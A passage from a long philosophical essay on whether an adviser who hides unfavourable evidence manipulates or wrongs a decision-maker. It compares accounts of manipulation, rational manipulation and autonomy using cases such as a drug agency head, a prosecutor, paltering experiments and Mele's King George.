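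The announced adviser and the prosecutor hide nothing, so they do not manipulate anyone under this definition. The careless adviser is harder to classify because his influence is hidden even from himself. The wording does not clearly exclude him, although "imposing" a hidden influence sounds deliberate.

Critics object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but not hidden. Alan Strudler's version avoids the objection because it treats concealment as sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. On his version, someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. Hidden selection meets this condition, because the agency head would refuse if she knew the partisan adviser's rule and reasoned correctly.

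Some officials, like many of Enke's participants, would know the rule and still not allow for it. Alan Ware's older definition may cover them, because Ware counts an influence as covert if the target either doesn't know about it or doesn't understand it.

Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which an influencer tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the influencer's own ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice. The partisan adviser manipulates the agency head in two ways: he gets her to believe that the sample is fair when he knows it isn't, and he gets her to attend only to the good news.

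The sincere adviser thinks the bad results would mislead her, so by his own standards he is directing her attention correctly. But he still relies on her false belief about the sample, which makes him a manipulator too. Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks people who manipulate others into doing what the manipulator thinks is right. This objection has less force against hidden selection, because even an adviser who believes the conclusion has to mislead her to lead her to it. The careless adviser doesn't try to mislead her, and the prosecutor and the adviser who announces his selection create no false belief.

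Anne Barnhill (2014) adds that the person must fall short in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against her self-interest. This condition fits customers better than officials. The agency head may lose nothing personally by approving a product that does not work, because the loss falls on the public. Barnhill's definition applies to the agency head only if her interests include doing her job well. The definition does not mention an attempt, so it might also cover the careless adviser.

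Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones. This closely fits the partisan adviser, because his three reports would barely have influenced the agency head if she had known how he chose them.

Joseph Raz writes that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Nobody perverted the agency head's reasoning, but the partisan and sincere advisers did pervert the way she reaches decisions if that includes how evidence gets to her. This wider reading suits an official better than a private person, because public agencies decide on the basis of briefings, so corrupting a briefing corrupts the agency's procedure. The careless adviser damages the same procedure by accident, and it is unclear whether that counts as perverting it. In the announced variant,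 the agency head can repair the damage. The prosecutor also shapes the judge's evidence, but he does so openly and under rules that give him this role.

### Accounts based on how the adviser chose

In 2018 Gorin proposed defining manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or subverts anyone's rationality. The partisan adviser fits this definition well. He can find three favourable reports in nearly any file, so what he sends hardly depends on whether there is good reason to approve.

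The announced adviser picks his reports in the same way, so he too seems to be a manipulator, even if the agency head sees through the selection and refuses. He could reply that the process includes his announcement, which lets her discount the reports and respond to the reasons she has. The careless adviser does not fail deliberately. The sincere adviser responds to his beliefs about the product but not to the record, and the definition does not settle which matters. The prosecutor is a partial case, because his investigation incriminates every guilty defendant but is also designed to incriminate some innocent ones.

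Massimo Renzo (2025) also denies that manipulators bypass reason. He argues that they exploit it by intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. She might fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. This is probably the best description of the partisan adviser, whose plan works because the agency head takes the reports seriously and applies her standard to them honestly. Renzo extends the account to paternalists, who impose an end of their own on a person even when that end is her success, as the sincere adviser does. The account does not cover the careless adviser, who intends no interference. The announced adviser leaves the agency head free to ask for the other reports, and if he refused to hand them over, he would be defying her openly rather than manipulating her.

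On Renzo's definition, whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge depends on what counts as a reason. The judge responds perfectly to the evidence she has. But if her reasons include the facts, the prosecutor has arranged for her to convict innocent people, which she has strong reason not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for both Gorin's later definition and Renzo's, because philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons and neither definition can be assessed until its author specifies which kind it uses.

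Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, locates the fault in something the manipulator fails to care about. Manipulators choose a method because it gets them what they want, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, which she does not care about at all. Klenk offers two conditions, and anyone who breaks either of them manipulates:

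- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer chose the method, it would reveal reasons to the person.

The partisan adviser breaks the first, because he would have sent the three reports even if they revealed nothing about the product, as long as they led to an approval. The careless adviser seems to break it too, since he would have passed on whatever lay at the top of the folder. But Klenk's manipulators are trying to get something, and the careless adviser wants nothing from her decision, so he is a bad adviser but probably not a manipulator. Whether anything without intentions can manipulate people matters more for automated advice (see "When an AI system selects the evidence").

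For the sincere and announced advisers, the verdict depends on motive. If the sincere adviser left out the bad results because he thought the other three showed her the real reasons more clearly, he cared about the right thing. If he left them out to secure the approval he thought best, he resembles a cafeteria manager who positions food so that pupils choose healthy items. Klenk counts that manager as manipulative. But Klenk allows that a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's actual benefits without manipulating anybody, even if he doesn't care about his readers' goals. The announced adviser is similar to this marketer if he disclosed his rule so that she could weigh the reports properly, but not if the agency forced him to disclose it and he hoped she would forget.

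In the prosecutor's case, Klenk's conditions do not fit the explanation for them. The judge convicts only when the evidence gives her enough reason to, so the prosecutor would have dropped a method that revealed no reasons. The method he chose does reveal some, so he meets both conditions. But he chose that method to win convictions, which is the attitude Klenk objects to. Klenk considers a similar case, in which the ultra-logical Mr Spock can be influenced only through written proofs. Klenk adds the second condition because he thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock. It is hard to see how that condition helps when the proofs, like the prosecutor's evidence, do reveal reasons.

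### Deceiving without manipulating, and the reverse

In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2017) distinguishes manipulation from deception by how each leads judgement astray. Deceivers give wrong information to someone whose judgement is working normally, while manipulators interfere with how that judgement works, for instance by deflecting attention. Manipulators can therefore cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone. Cohen imagines a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones, but the company has told them nothing false, even by implication. Similarly, a homeowner who scents the house with pine to raise offers manipulates buyers, but would deceive them by concealing a defect.

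Hidden selection is more like the concealed defect, because the agency head's judgement works properly and the data mislead her. This is a difficulty for Cohen, who argues that when somebody creates false beliefs by communicating truths, the fault must lie in how the listener's judgement operates. The agency head makes no error, and every report is true. Cohen can answer that the packet communicates a falsehood, since he counts what competent listeners would ordinarily take a message to imply as part of what it communicates. An official who receives three reports from an adviser for a decision would ordinarily take them to be a fair basis for it. On this reading, the partisan and sincere advisers deceive the agency head.

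Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, adds that withholding information is deception only under certain conditions, such as when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. An adviser to a public agency normally has such a duty. If he announces that he sends only favourable reports, he removes the expectation, though perhaps not the duty. On Cohen's account, the careless adviser neither deceives nor manipulates, because both require some intention.

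An announcement does not rule out manipulation. Cohen describes pharmaceutical companies that send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know what the representatives want, but the visits still influence what they prescribe. An adviser who announces his rule, confident that the agency head will not adjust for it, may be doing much the same.

Sending everything isn't always a safeguard either. In the earlier article, Cohen points out that someone can mislead a listener by telling the whole truth in so much detail that she loses track of it. If the ten trial reports were a thousand pages each, the agency head might learn little beyond what the adviser put at the top.

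Cohen's 2025 book abandons a strict definition of manipulation. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Relevant features include getting into the target's head, exploiting vulnerabilities, concealment, unwanted effects and departing from what people expect. The partisan adviser's influence has nearly all of these. He knows the agency head's standard and sends just enough reports to meet it. The prosecutor knows his judge's standard just as precisely, but he works openly and in a role where people expect advocacy.

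### Which verdicts depend on the false belief

The table applies the main accounts to the agency and prosecutor cases. "Yes" means the adviser or prosecutor manipulates the decider. The last row uses Cohen's distinction between deceiving and manipulating, and assumes the agency head allows for an announced rule.

| Account | Partisan | Sincere | Announced | Careless | Prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
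| Dennett: reason not involved | No | No | No | No | No |
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Yes, unless easy to discover | Yes, unless easy to discover | No | Unclear | No |
| Raz: perverted decision-making | Yes, if this includes the briefing | Yes, if this includes the briefing | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Noggle: trickery | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Barnhill: trickery against self-interest | Only if it harms her interests | Only if it harms her interests | No | Possibly | No |
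| Gorin's 2018 definition: failure to track reasons | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No | Partly |
| Renzo: exploited agency | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | Depends on which reasons count |
| Klenk: carelessness about reasons | Yes | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Probably not | Unclear |
| Cohen: deception or manipulation | Deception | Deception | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Barnhill has since suggested that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. The agency case has two of these features. The agency head believes something false about the sample, and the partisan adviser does not care whether his reports give her good reason to approve.

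Cohen's verdict of deception depends on the official's false belief that the three reports were representative, and so does most of Noggle's case against the two advisers who hide the selection. This is a weakness because the official may not have that belief. If she never thought about the missing reports, as many of Enke's participants never thought about the hidden numbers, she would approve without assuming that the three were representative. Noggle could still say that her attention was faulty, but that would apply only to the partisan adviser's influence, since the sincere adviser thinks the unfavourable trials do not deserve her attention. The definition of Susser and colleagues fits this case better because it requires only that she is unaware of the influence.

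Gorin's later definition and Klenk's do not require the false belief, since they concern how the adviser chose what to send. But they also apply to an adviser who has eight favourable trials out of ten and sends all ten reports only because he knows they will get him approval. He may be a manipulator, since Gorin accepts that people can manipulate others when they offer good reasons. Yet the agency head has the full record and decides on it correctly, so even if he manipulated her, that would be a poor reason to say the decision was not hers.

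The prosecutor's judge has no false belief either, and the accounts disagree about her. A case from Joel Rudinow suggests why. A man who wants to be admitted to a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manipulated the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist's situation. The prosecutor likewise leaves the judge's beliefs accurate and arranges the evidence so that she reaches the verdict he wants by her own standard. However, the psychiatrist acts against her own judgement and the judge does not, so it is harder to say that the prosecutor has manipulated the judge.

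Someone investigating a real approval would need different evidence for each feature. To establish the false belief, they would have to find out what the official took the three reports to be, and she may not remember having had a view. They could look for evidence of the adviser's indifference in his other files. If he sent three favourable reports whether the rest of the record was good or bad, he was not responding to the reasons for approval.

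## Whether hiding the selection wrongs the decider

Even if eight of the ten trials were favourable, so that the adviser's selection made no difference to the outcome, the agency head may still be angry when she learns of it. The adviser decided, without asking her, which facts about the product she would see. Her complaint is about how he treated her, so it doesn't depend on whether her decision was right or on which definition of manipulation is correct.

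### Anna and Bob

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defends this kind of complaint with an example about two people discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She accepts that the facts are true but thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Everything she does tell him is accurate and relevant, and she believes what she is arguing for. Breakey calls what she does "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

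1. The persuader aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable, so that a careful and fully informed person would accept it.
3. She knows of true evidence that she suspects the listener would count as important evidence against the thesis.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she is worried that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

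If Anna had left the facts out only to keep the discussion on track, not to win, she would not meet the first condition. She also isn't being manipulative if she leaves out facts she knows Bob already has, since he can bring them up himself.

Of the four advisers in the agency case, only the sincere one fits the definition. Even he may have trouble meeting the second condition, because with the earlier numbers, a fully informed person who reasoned correctly would put the product at 50%. He therefore needs another reason to discount the bad trials, such as a faulty instrument. But if he has such a reason, he could send the bad reports with a note explaining it. He needs to hide them only if he expects her to reject his explanation, and she might be right to reject it.

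The partisan adviser doesn't care whether the product works, so he falls outside the definition. It would be odd if caring less about the truth let him escape blame, and Breakey doesn't suggest that it does. An argument that fails one of the conditions may still be wrong to make, possibly for the same reasons. The careless adviser never opened the rest of the folder, so he knew of no evidence to suppress. The agency head can complain that he neglected his job, but not that he selected her evidence. The announced adviser gave her a compelling reason to expect one-sided reports, so she can decide whether his advice is worth having and look elsewhere for the rest of the evidence.

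### Limited space, emphasis and advocacy

Because time is limited, Breakey allows persuaders to spend it on the points they think most important. They may also put those points first and frame the discussion around them. But limited time doesn't excuse leaving out awkward evidence when a long document or a series of meetings gave the persuader room to mention it. Nor is she excused if she mentions it in the small print so that the listener will miss it.

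Breakey would not have objected if the agency head's adviser had sent the three favourable reports in full, placed them on top, and written on the first page that five other trials had gone badly.

Listeners sometimes have good reason to expect a one-sided case. Jurors know that court rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Everybody expects salespeople and politicians to argue for their own side. In a quarrel, the other person's hostility is enough warning. A scientist's listeners can hardly expect her to raise pseudoscientific objections to her own work.

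Breakey requires the reason to be *compelling*, because people often misjudge what others expect of them. A newspaper columnist with a clear ideological position is not officially an advocate, and some columnists discuss the best arguments against their views. A doctor recommending a treatment is supposed to stick to medical science but also to get informed consent, so the patient may expect to hear anything that might matter to her. Someone whose best friend sells cars may expect the friend to be frank about a car's faults.

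The agency head would have a complaint of Breakey's kind if a member of her own staff had sent the three reports, but not if the manufacturer's lawyer had. A scientist who works for the manufacturer and also sits on the agency's advisory panel is a harder case. He may think everyone knows whose side he is on, while she assumes he speaks as an independent expert. If she has reason to assume this, he may be wronging her without realising it. He could avoid this by telling her that he is arguing for the product.

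### Three grounds for complaint

Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong because it disrespects the listener's consent, her epistemic autonomy and her personal autonomy.

The argument from consent is Kantian. People who discuss something rely on shared standards. If one of them secretly departs from those standards for a purpose the other doesn't share, he treats the other as a mere means. The agency head wants to decide on all the evidence she would consider relevant, and she hasn't agreed to anything else. Breakey also draws on B. J. Diggs, who observed in 1964 that persuading goes further than advising, because the persuader has already decided what the other person should believe and is trying to get her to believe it. Persuaders therefore tend to present their case as thorough, which makes it more convincing. The adviser who hides seven reports benefits from seeming thorough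 in this way.

Under Breakey's "sunlight test", a practice fails if it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent. The partisan adviser's practice fails badly, since a decider who reasoned correctly would never approve if the adviser announced his selection rule. The test requires understanding as well as disclosure, so the adviser can't pass it by pointing out that a decider who ignored the announced rule, as many of Enke's participants did, would still approve.

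Some practices that need secrecy are acceptable because the person affected agreed to it beforehand. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the placebo. An agency head could likewise ask her staff to keep applicants' names from her so that she isn't biased. She has to understand and accept only the policy, since knowing the details would defeat its purpose.

Respecting someone's *epistemic autonomy* means treating her as capable of weighing reasons for herself. The sincere adviser thinks the agency head would weigh the bad trials wrongly, so he does the weighing for her without telling her. Breakey thinks this is disrespectful even if the adviser is right, and adds that it often does practical harm. The agency head's belief is fragile because she doesn't know the case against it. If a journalist later asks her about the five bad trials, she will have no answer,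 and she may stop trusting the adviser on other matters where he is reliable. Any flaw in her reasoning that worried him also goes uncorrected, and he loses the chance to find out if he was the one weighing the trials wrongly.

This complaint fits the partisan adviser less well. His plan relies on her drawing the correct conclusion from three good results, so he does not think her reasoning is poor. She can still object that he used her judgement as an instrument.

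The argument from *personal autonomy* would apply even if the adviser reasoned much better than the decider. People's reasoning is for running their own lives, so being cleverer than someone does not entitle you to run theirs. Breakey thinks choosing what to learn, and from whom, is part of running one's life. He also argues that manipulating someone's beliefs makes the choices based on them less self-determined.

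Approving a product is part of the agency head's job, not her private life, so this argument needs adjusting. Perhaps the closest equivalent is jurisdiction. The law gave the decision to her, and an adviser with better judgement still has no authority to make it. But on that view, the agency or the public may be wronged as much as she personally is.

### Withholding misleading truths for the decider's benefit

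The sincere adviser can reply that he left her better informed. If the bad trials really were misleading, she now believes something true that she would otherwise have rejected. Philosophers call this "epistemic paternalism", which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. Alvin Goldman discussed it in 1991, using courtroom rules of evidence as one example, and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended it in a 2013 book.

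According to Breakey, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that appeals to personal autonomy don't count against controlling people's evidence to make their beliefs more accurate. He relies on Joseph Raz, who wrote that paternalism doesn't interfere with autonomy in matters that everybody values only as a means to something else. Jurors want accurate beliefs so that they can reach just verdicts, and drug researchers want them so that medicines will be safe. On this argument, controlling their evidence takes away nothing that they value for its own sake.

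Breakey answers that this depends on what the person herself values, and people value thinking things through for themselves. But he concedes that jurors and drug researchers may be exceptions. They mainly want to get the answer right, so they would expect and accept restrictions that helped them do so.

The agency head is more like a juror than Bob. She is deciding on behalf of the public, and it would be strange for her to care more about making up her own mind than about whether the product works. This weakens her complaint about personal autonomy. However, jurors know that rules of evidence exist, and the courts did not write those rules to convict a particular defendant. The adviser made up his rule for this product and kept it secret. If she mainly wants accuracy, she would let him filter the trials only if he were better at judging them than she is, and she can't assess that without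 knowing that he is filtering them.

The adviser may also be badly placed to assess it. Ahlstrom-Vij himself says that people overestimate their own rationality, and Breakey points out that anyone planning to correct other people's beliefs has the same bias. If the adviser can find three good reports in almost any file, and sends them whenever he thinks a product works, her approvals are roughly as reliable as his opinion. She thinks she is applying a 70% standard to the evidence, but what she approves depends on his standard for judging that a product works.

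Stephen John made a more radical proposal in a 2018 paper on communicating climate science. He thinks the public has an idealised picture of science. When people learn that respectable scientists sometimes hold dogmatically to a view or exclude data, as some did in the "climategate" controversy, they wrongly begin to doubt that the planet is warming. John concludes that scientists have an ethical reason to hide how science works, because experts' duties to the public depend on what will improve the public's beliefs. Breakey objects that this would be rational manipulation by a whole profession. Lawyers also withhold things, but the public knows they do, and laws and institutions regulate the practice. John acknowledges that hiding how science works might even reinforce the idealised picture that caused the doubts.

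Breakey allows that hiding evidence might be justified in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, just as violating an innocent person's rights might be justified to prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to see how the agency case could be one of these, since there was time to write a briefing, and a refusal could presumably have been reconsidered once somebody explained what was wrong with the bad trials.

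### Whether she should have looked further

The adviser might say that the decider is responsible for her own beliefs, since she could have called the laboratory and asked how many trials it had run. Diggs thought that listeners do have responsibilities of this kind. But we don't excuse a liar because his victim could have checked. Breakey replies that a listener doesn't know what she doesn't know, especially when the persuader has presented himself as trustworthy and well informed.

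This reply seems right about the adviser. If she had to verify everything he sent, there would be little point in having him. But it doesn't show that she did nothing wrong. If the three reports were numbered 2, 5 and 9, she had an obvious reason to ask about the others. Both could be at fault, he for hiding reports and she for not noticing that some were missing (see "Who answers for the decision").

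### How speakers and listeners judge misleading truths

Rogers and colleagues ran several experiments on how people judge paltering once they learn about it. A palterer wants the listener to believe something false, and Anna doesn't, so the results are more relevant to the partisan adviser than to the sincere one.

In one experiment, 80 students played the owners of a piece of land, and each negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. When the student asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by truthfully saying that the firm had only ever developed residential property. The students wrote down the lowest price they would accept, then learned the buyer's real plan and rated the buyer's honesty. In a separate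 online experiment, 155 people read a similar exchange and rated it. All the ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the listeners reported | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price they would accept (face to face) | $53.6m | $46.5m | $45.2m |
| Buyer's honesty (face to face) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| How unethical the answer was (online) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Trust in the buyer (online) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
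| Willingness to negotiate again (online) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Paltering lowered the price about as much as lying did, and listeners judged it about as harshly. None of the differences between the two in the table is statistically significant. The groups were fairly small, though, and liars scored slightly worse on honesty and trust, so people may see a modest difference that these experiments couldn't detect.

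People who palter judge themselves less harshly than the people they mislead do. The researchers asked 258 people to imagine buying or selling a used car that had twice needed a mechanic because it wouldn't start. The sellers imagined answering a question about engine problems by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. They rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while the buyers, who learned the truth after the sale, rated the seller's at 2.5. The wording may explain part of this gap. The buyers read that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts and created the opposite impression, whereas the sellers read only that the buyer had left without knowing about the problems.

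The researchers also had 98 pairs of people negotiate over land by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. When buyers were told to be honest, they rated themselves at 6.1 and the sellers rated them at 4.6. This gap was smaller, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge themselves more kindly than others do, but weaker evidence that paltering widens the gap.

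People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In another experiment, 550 people answered a buyer's question about a car's past problems. Of those who could either tell the truth or palter, 71% paltered. Of those who could either tell the truth or lie, only 55% lied, even though lying gave them an 80% chance of a sale and paltering gave 60%. An adviser who would never forge a trial report might hide seven real ones without feeling dishonest.

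These were all negotiations, where people should expect the other side to be selective. On Breakey's account, that expectation can remove a listener's complaint about missing evidence, but these listeners objected anyway, perhaps because they had asked a direct question. Another experiment gives this explanation some support, although it involved speakers judging themselves. In it, 255 people imagined that they had paltered about a car's engine. Those whom the buyer had asked about the engine rated their own ethics at 2.7, while those who had volunteered the statement rated theirs at 3.4. An advocate may therefore have less freedom to leave something out once somebody asks him about it. If the agency head asks how the other trials went, her adviser has to tell her, refuse to answer, or mislead her in a way that he would find harder to excuse.

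The paper's final version, from 2017, also includes a survey of 184 executives, whose answers are less striking than those of the 65 in the earlier version. About half said that they paltered in some or most negotiations, and 32% considered it honest. One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about who collected the data for this paper, three of her co-authors say that she was involved only in collecting the survey data, and the fourth does not know. The experiments on how speakers and listeners judge paltering don't depend on the survey.

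### Good reasons and interference

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic, when the persuader distrusts the listener's ability to reason for herself, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. A father might give his adult daughter a complete case for one career before she has begun to think about it. Even if he is right on every point, he has taken away her chance to work it out herself. Breakey quotes Tsai's remark that "having one's choice count as 'one's own'" also matters in some decisions.

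Tsai's argument applies only partly to the agency. An official who asks for advice can hardly object when her adviser gives her reasons, so he isn't intruding. The sincere adviser does distrust her judgement, even though weighing the evidence is her job. But he conveys no distrust while the selection is hidden, so any insult comes only when she discovers the selection.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that giving someone reasons can be objectionable. Tsai argues that it is objectionable because it undermines the value of the person's life, whereas the reply argues that it is wrong because it goes against her will. The reply's explanation is easier to apply to an official, because a misleading briefing probably has little effect on the value of her life but is plainly against her will if she wants to see all the trials.

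Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that wrongful manipulation violates a right against other people's interference, whatever its effect on the victim's reasoning. She rejects the Reasoning View, which she says most philosophers hold. On this view, manipulating somebody is wrong because it impairs or circumvents her practical reasoning, or influences it in a non-rational way. Gibert argues that the view rests on the mistaken idea that manipulation is wrong when and because it prevents people from acting autonomously. We sometimes call rights against interference "autonomy rights", but they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Someone who secretly reads your letters, for example, interferes with you even if you go on making decisions as well as before.

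If Gibert is right, we have to ask what the agency head has a right to. She probably has a strong claim to the reports, since an adviser on her staff holds them on the agency's behalf. The partisan and sincere advisers both violate that claim, although her reasoning is sound either way. The announced adviser may violate it too if he refuses to hand over the rest of the file, even though on Breakey's account his announcement means he isn't rationally manipulating her. The manufacturer's lawyer may owe her only what the law requires him to disclose.

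Parmer (2024) disputes some of Gibert's evidence. Gibert's examples of permissible manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and Parmer points out that people disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable there. The paltering experiments support this for negotiation. Parmer also thinks the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. If it is, an adviser who hides reports has to justify himself even if nobody can say exactly which right he violated.

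### Wronging her without taking over the decision

An adviser can therefore wrong the agency head while the decision remains hers. In the case where eight of the ten trials were favourable, he hid seven of the reports, which disregarded her consent and her ability to judge the evidence. But she applied her own standard, the full record supports her approval, and she would approve again if she saw it, so there is little reason to call the decision his. He owes her an apology and the missing reports, but she need not reverse the approval.

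Breakey's argument from personal autonomy connects the two questions more closely, because he thinks successful manipulation makes a person's later choices less self-determined. His claim is more plausible in the original case, where the decider would have refused if she had seen the full record. Even there, showing that the adviser treated her badly doesn't show how much control she lost. On Gibert's view, the adviser could violate her rights without affecting her capacity to act autonomously at all.

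A decision may also fail to be the decider's own even though no one has wronged her. Suppose she is overworked, tells her adviser to send her only the reasons to approve, and signs off without asking for anything else. He isn't wronging her, since he is doing what she asked, but he may now be making the agency's decisions (see "Whether the decider still governed the choice"). The public might have a complaint about this arrangement that her consent can't settle.

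## Whether the decider still governed the choice

The partisan adviser wronged the agency head by hiding seven reports, but it does not follow that he made her decision for her. Some philosophers think she lost control because she lacked a fact that would have changed her mind, whatever the reason she lacked it. Others think she lost control only if somebody used her ignorance to direct her. Both groups conclude that she lost control in the partisan adviser's case, but they disagree about the careless adviser, who left her with the same reports and the same false belief but was not trying to influence her decision.

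### Facts that would have changed her mind

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues against the first view, which he calls the Standard View. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's version, in their 1986 book on informed consent, is that an action is less than fully autonomous to the extent that the person's understanding of it rests on false beliefs about relevant matters. The most plausible version concerns deal-breakers, facts that would have changed the decision if the decider had known them, such as the five bad trials in the agency head's case.

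Tom Dougherty's example of a deal-breaker involves a pair of antique skis. Candace asks Courtney to store them for her. Stalin once owned the skis, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything that belonged to a dictator. In one version, Candace knows all this and keeps quiet about the skis' history. In the other, neither woman knows about Stalin. Dougherty was writing about consent, but Taylor uses the example to construct an argument about autonomy for the Standard View:

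1. When Candace hides the history, Courtney does not govern her decision to store the skis.
2. Whether Courtney governs her decision depends on facts about Courtney, such as what she believes and says.
3. Those facts are the same in both versions.
4. So Courtney does not govern her decision in the second version either, although nobody deceived her.

Candace's blamelessness in the second version is a fact only about her. By the same reasoning, the careless adviser's innocence cannot restore the agency head's control, because he left her in the same state of mind as the partisan adviser would have.

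Sarah Buss's argument about authorisation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (see "The question and a case to test it on") explains how ignorance could have this effect. Courtney authorised storing the skis, but not storing a dictator's property, which she thought she was avoiding. Gerald Dworkin considers this the strongest reason to think a deceived person's decision is not her own. He says it also applies to false beliefs that nobody caused.

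Buss's argument depends on how we describe the action. Mele (2022), in *Autonomy and Beliefs*, describes Dan, who says something about a party and ruins the surprise. Dan speaks intentionally but does not intentionally ruin the surprise. Similarly, the agency head intentionally approved the product, but she did not intentionally approve a product that had failed half its trials. Buss gives a good reason to say that she never authorised the approval under the second description, but it is less clear that she therefore failed to govern it under the first.

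The argument also requires the person to believe falsely that she is avoiding the thing she does. An official who never thought about the missing reports has no such belief. Taylor says that Arnon Keren and Ori Lev hold that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. If they are right, an official who asked herself whether the three reports were representative, and wrongly decided they were, lost some control that an official who never considered the question kept. That is an odd result, because the first official was more careful.

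### A king whose staff control what he learns

Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* contains a case much closer to the agency, which Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) quotes at length. King George cares above all about doing what is best for his kingdom, but he learns about it only through his staff. He makes laws based on what they tell him, and amends them based on their reports of how the laws are working. But the staff want to enrich themselves at the people's expense. They know what the king wants, so they give him whatever false information will lead him to make laws that benefit them. Mele concludes that George "plainly is not ruling autonomously".

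Mele thinks a person's deliberation can fail to be autonomous in three ways. Her values might not be her own, she might reason badly, for instance because of confirmation bias, or she might be "informationally cut off", which means that her lack of information leaves her with no control over whether she achieves her aims. George has only the third problem. Even if he made the best plan he could and carried it out perfectly, he would be no more likely to succeed than by luck.

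George's staff lie to him, whereas the agency head's adviser sends only true reports. But the staff could also have misled George with true reports, by telling him about every village that prospered under a new tax and none that it ruined. Mele's condition concerns what George can achieve, so it would apply to this version in the same way.

Whether the agency head meets the condition depends on how we measure success. Under hidden selection, she makes the right decision about 58% of the time, counting both approvals of products that work and refusals of products that don't, which is slightly better than tossing a coin. But this figure weights both kinds of mistake equally, and by her own standard she would do better to refuse everything. Relatedly, Weimer notes that it is often unclear how likely someone is to succeed by chance. The agency head could also have called the laboratory, while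 George had no other source. Mele offers the condition only as sufficient for being cut off, so she might fail to govern her decision even if she doesn't meet it.

Weimer thinks Mele is wrong about George and compares him to a fourteenth-century alchemist who wants to turn lead into gold. The alchemist studies the best information available, makes a careful plan and carries it out. Nothing anyone knew at the time could have given him a better chance than luck. Yet he chose his aim and decided how to pursue it, so he seems to be directing his own work. Weimer concludes that George and the alchemist lack success, not autonomy. On his alternative condition, a person needs access only to enough information to make a plan she would rationally consider promising and feasible. The agency head easily meets this condition, even when the selection of evidence is hidden.

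An obvious reply is that someone deceived George but not the alchemist. Weimer answers that this is only a moral difference between the causes of their false beliefs and does not affect how well either man can direct himself. He points out that Mele accepts something similar about values. In one of Mele's examples, random electromagnetic fields in the Bermuda Triangle replace a person's values, and she loses as much autonomy as if brainwashers had replaced them.

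But the difference is also one of control. Lead behaves the same way whatever the alchemist tries, while George's staff change what they tell him depending on what he is planning, so that his laws keep serving them. The partisan adviser can do the same. If the agency head had demanded 80% confidence, the adviser would have sent a fourth favourable report. Someone who adapts to another person's standards to get a particular decision from her has a kind of control over her that bad luck does not, even if he is doing nothing wrong.

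Mele has since defended the claim that an agent's beliefs can make her action non-autonomous. In one of his examples in *Autonomy and Beliefs*, someone is deceived into investing her savings and loses everything to the person who deceived her. She plausibly did not invest autonomously. But she was both mistaken and under someone else's direction, so the example does not show which of these mattered.

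Suzy Killmister's position is harder to classify. Taylor lists her 2013 article "Autonomy and False Beliefs" among defences of the Standard View, while Mele says that she follows Weimer on information. These descriptions may be compatible, since someone could hold that false beliefs reduce autonomy, but not because they make success less likely. In her 2015 talk *Autonomy Under Epistemic Limitations*, Killmister started from the observation that everybody has false beliefs about the world and their own feelings. Anyone who thinks that false beliefs reduce autonomy has to explain why we have much autonomy left.

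### Taylor's raccoons

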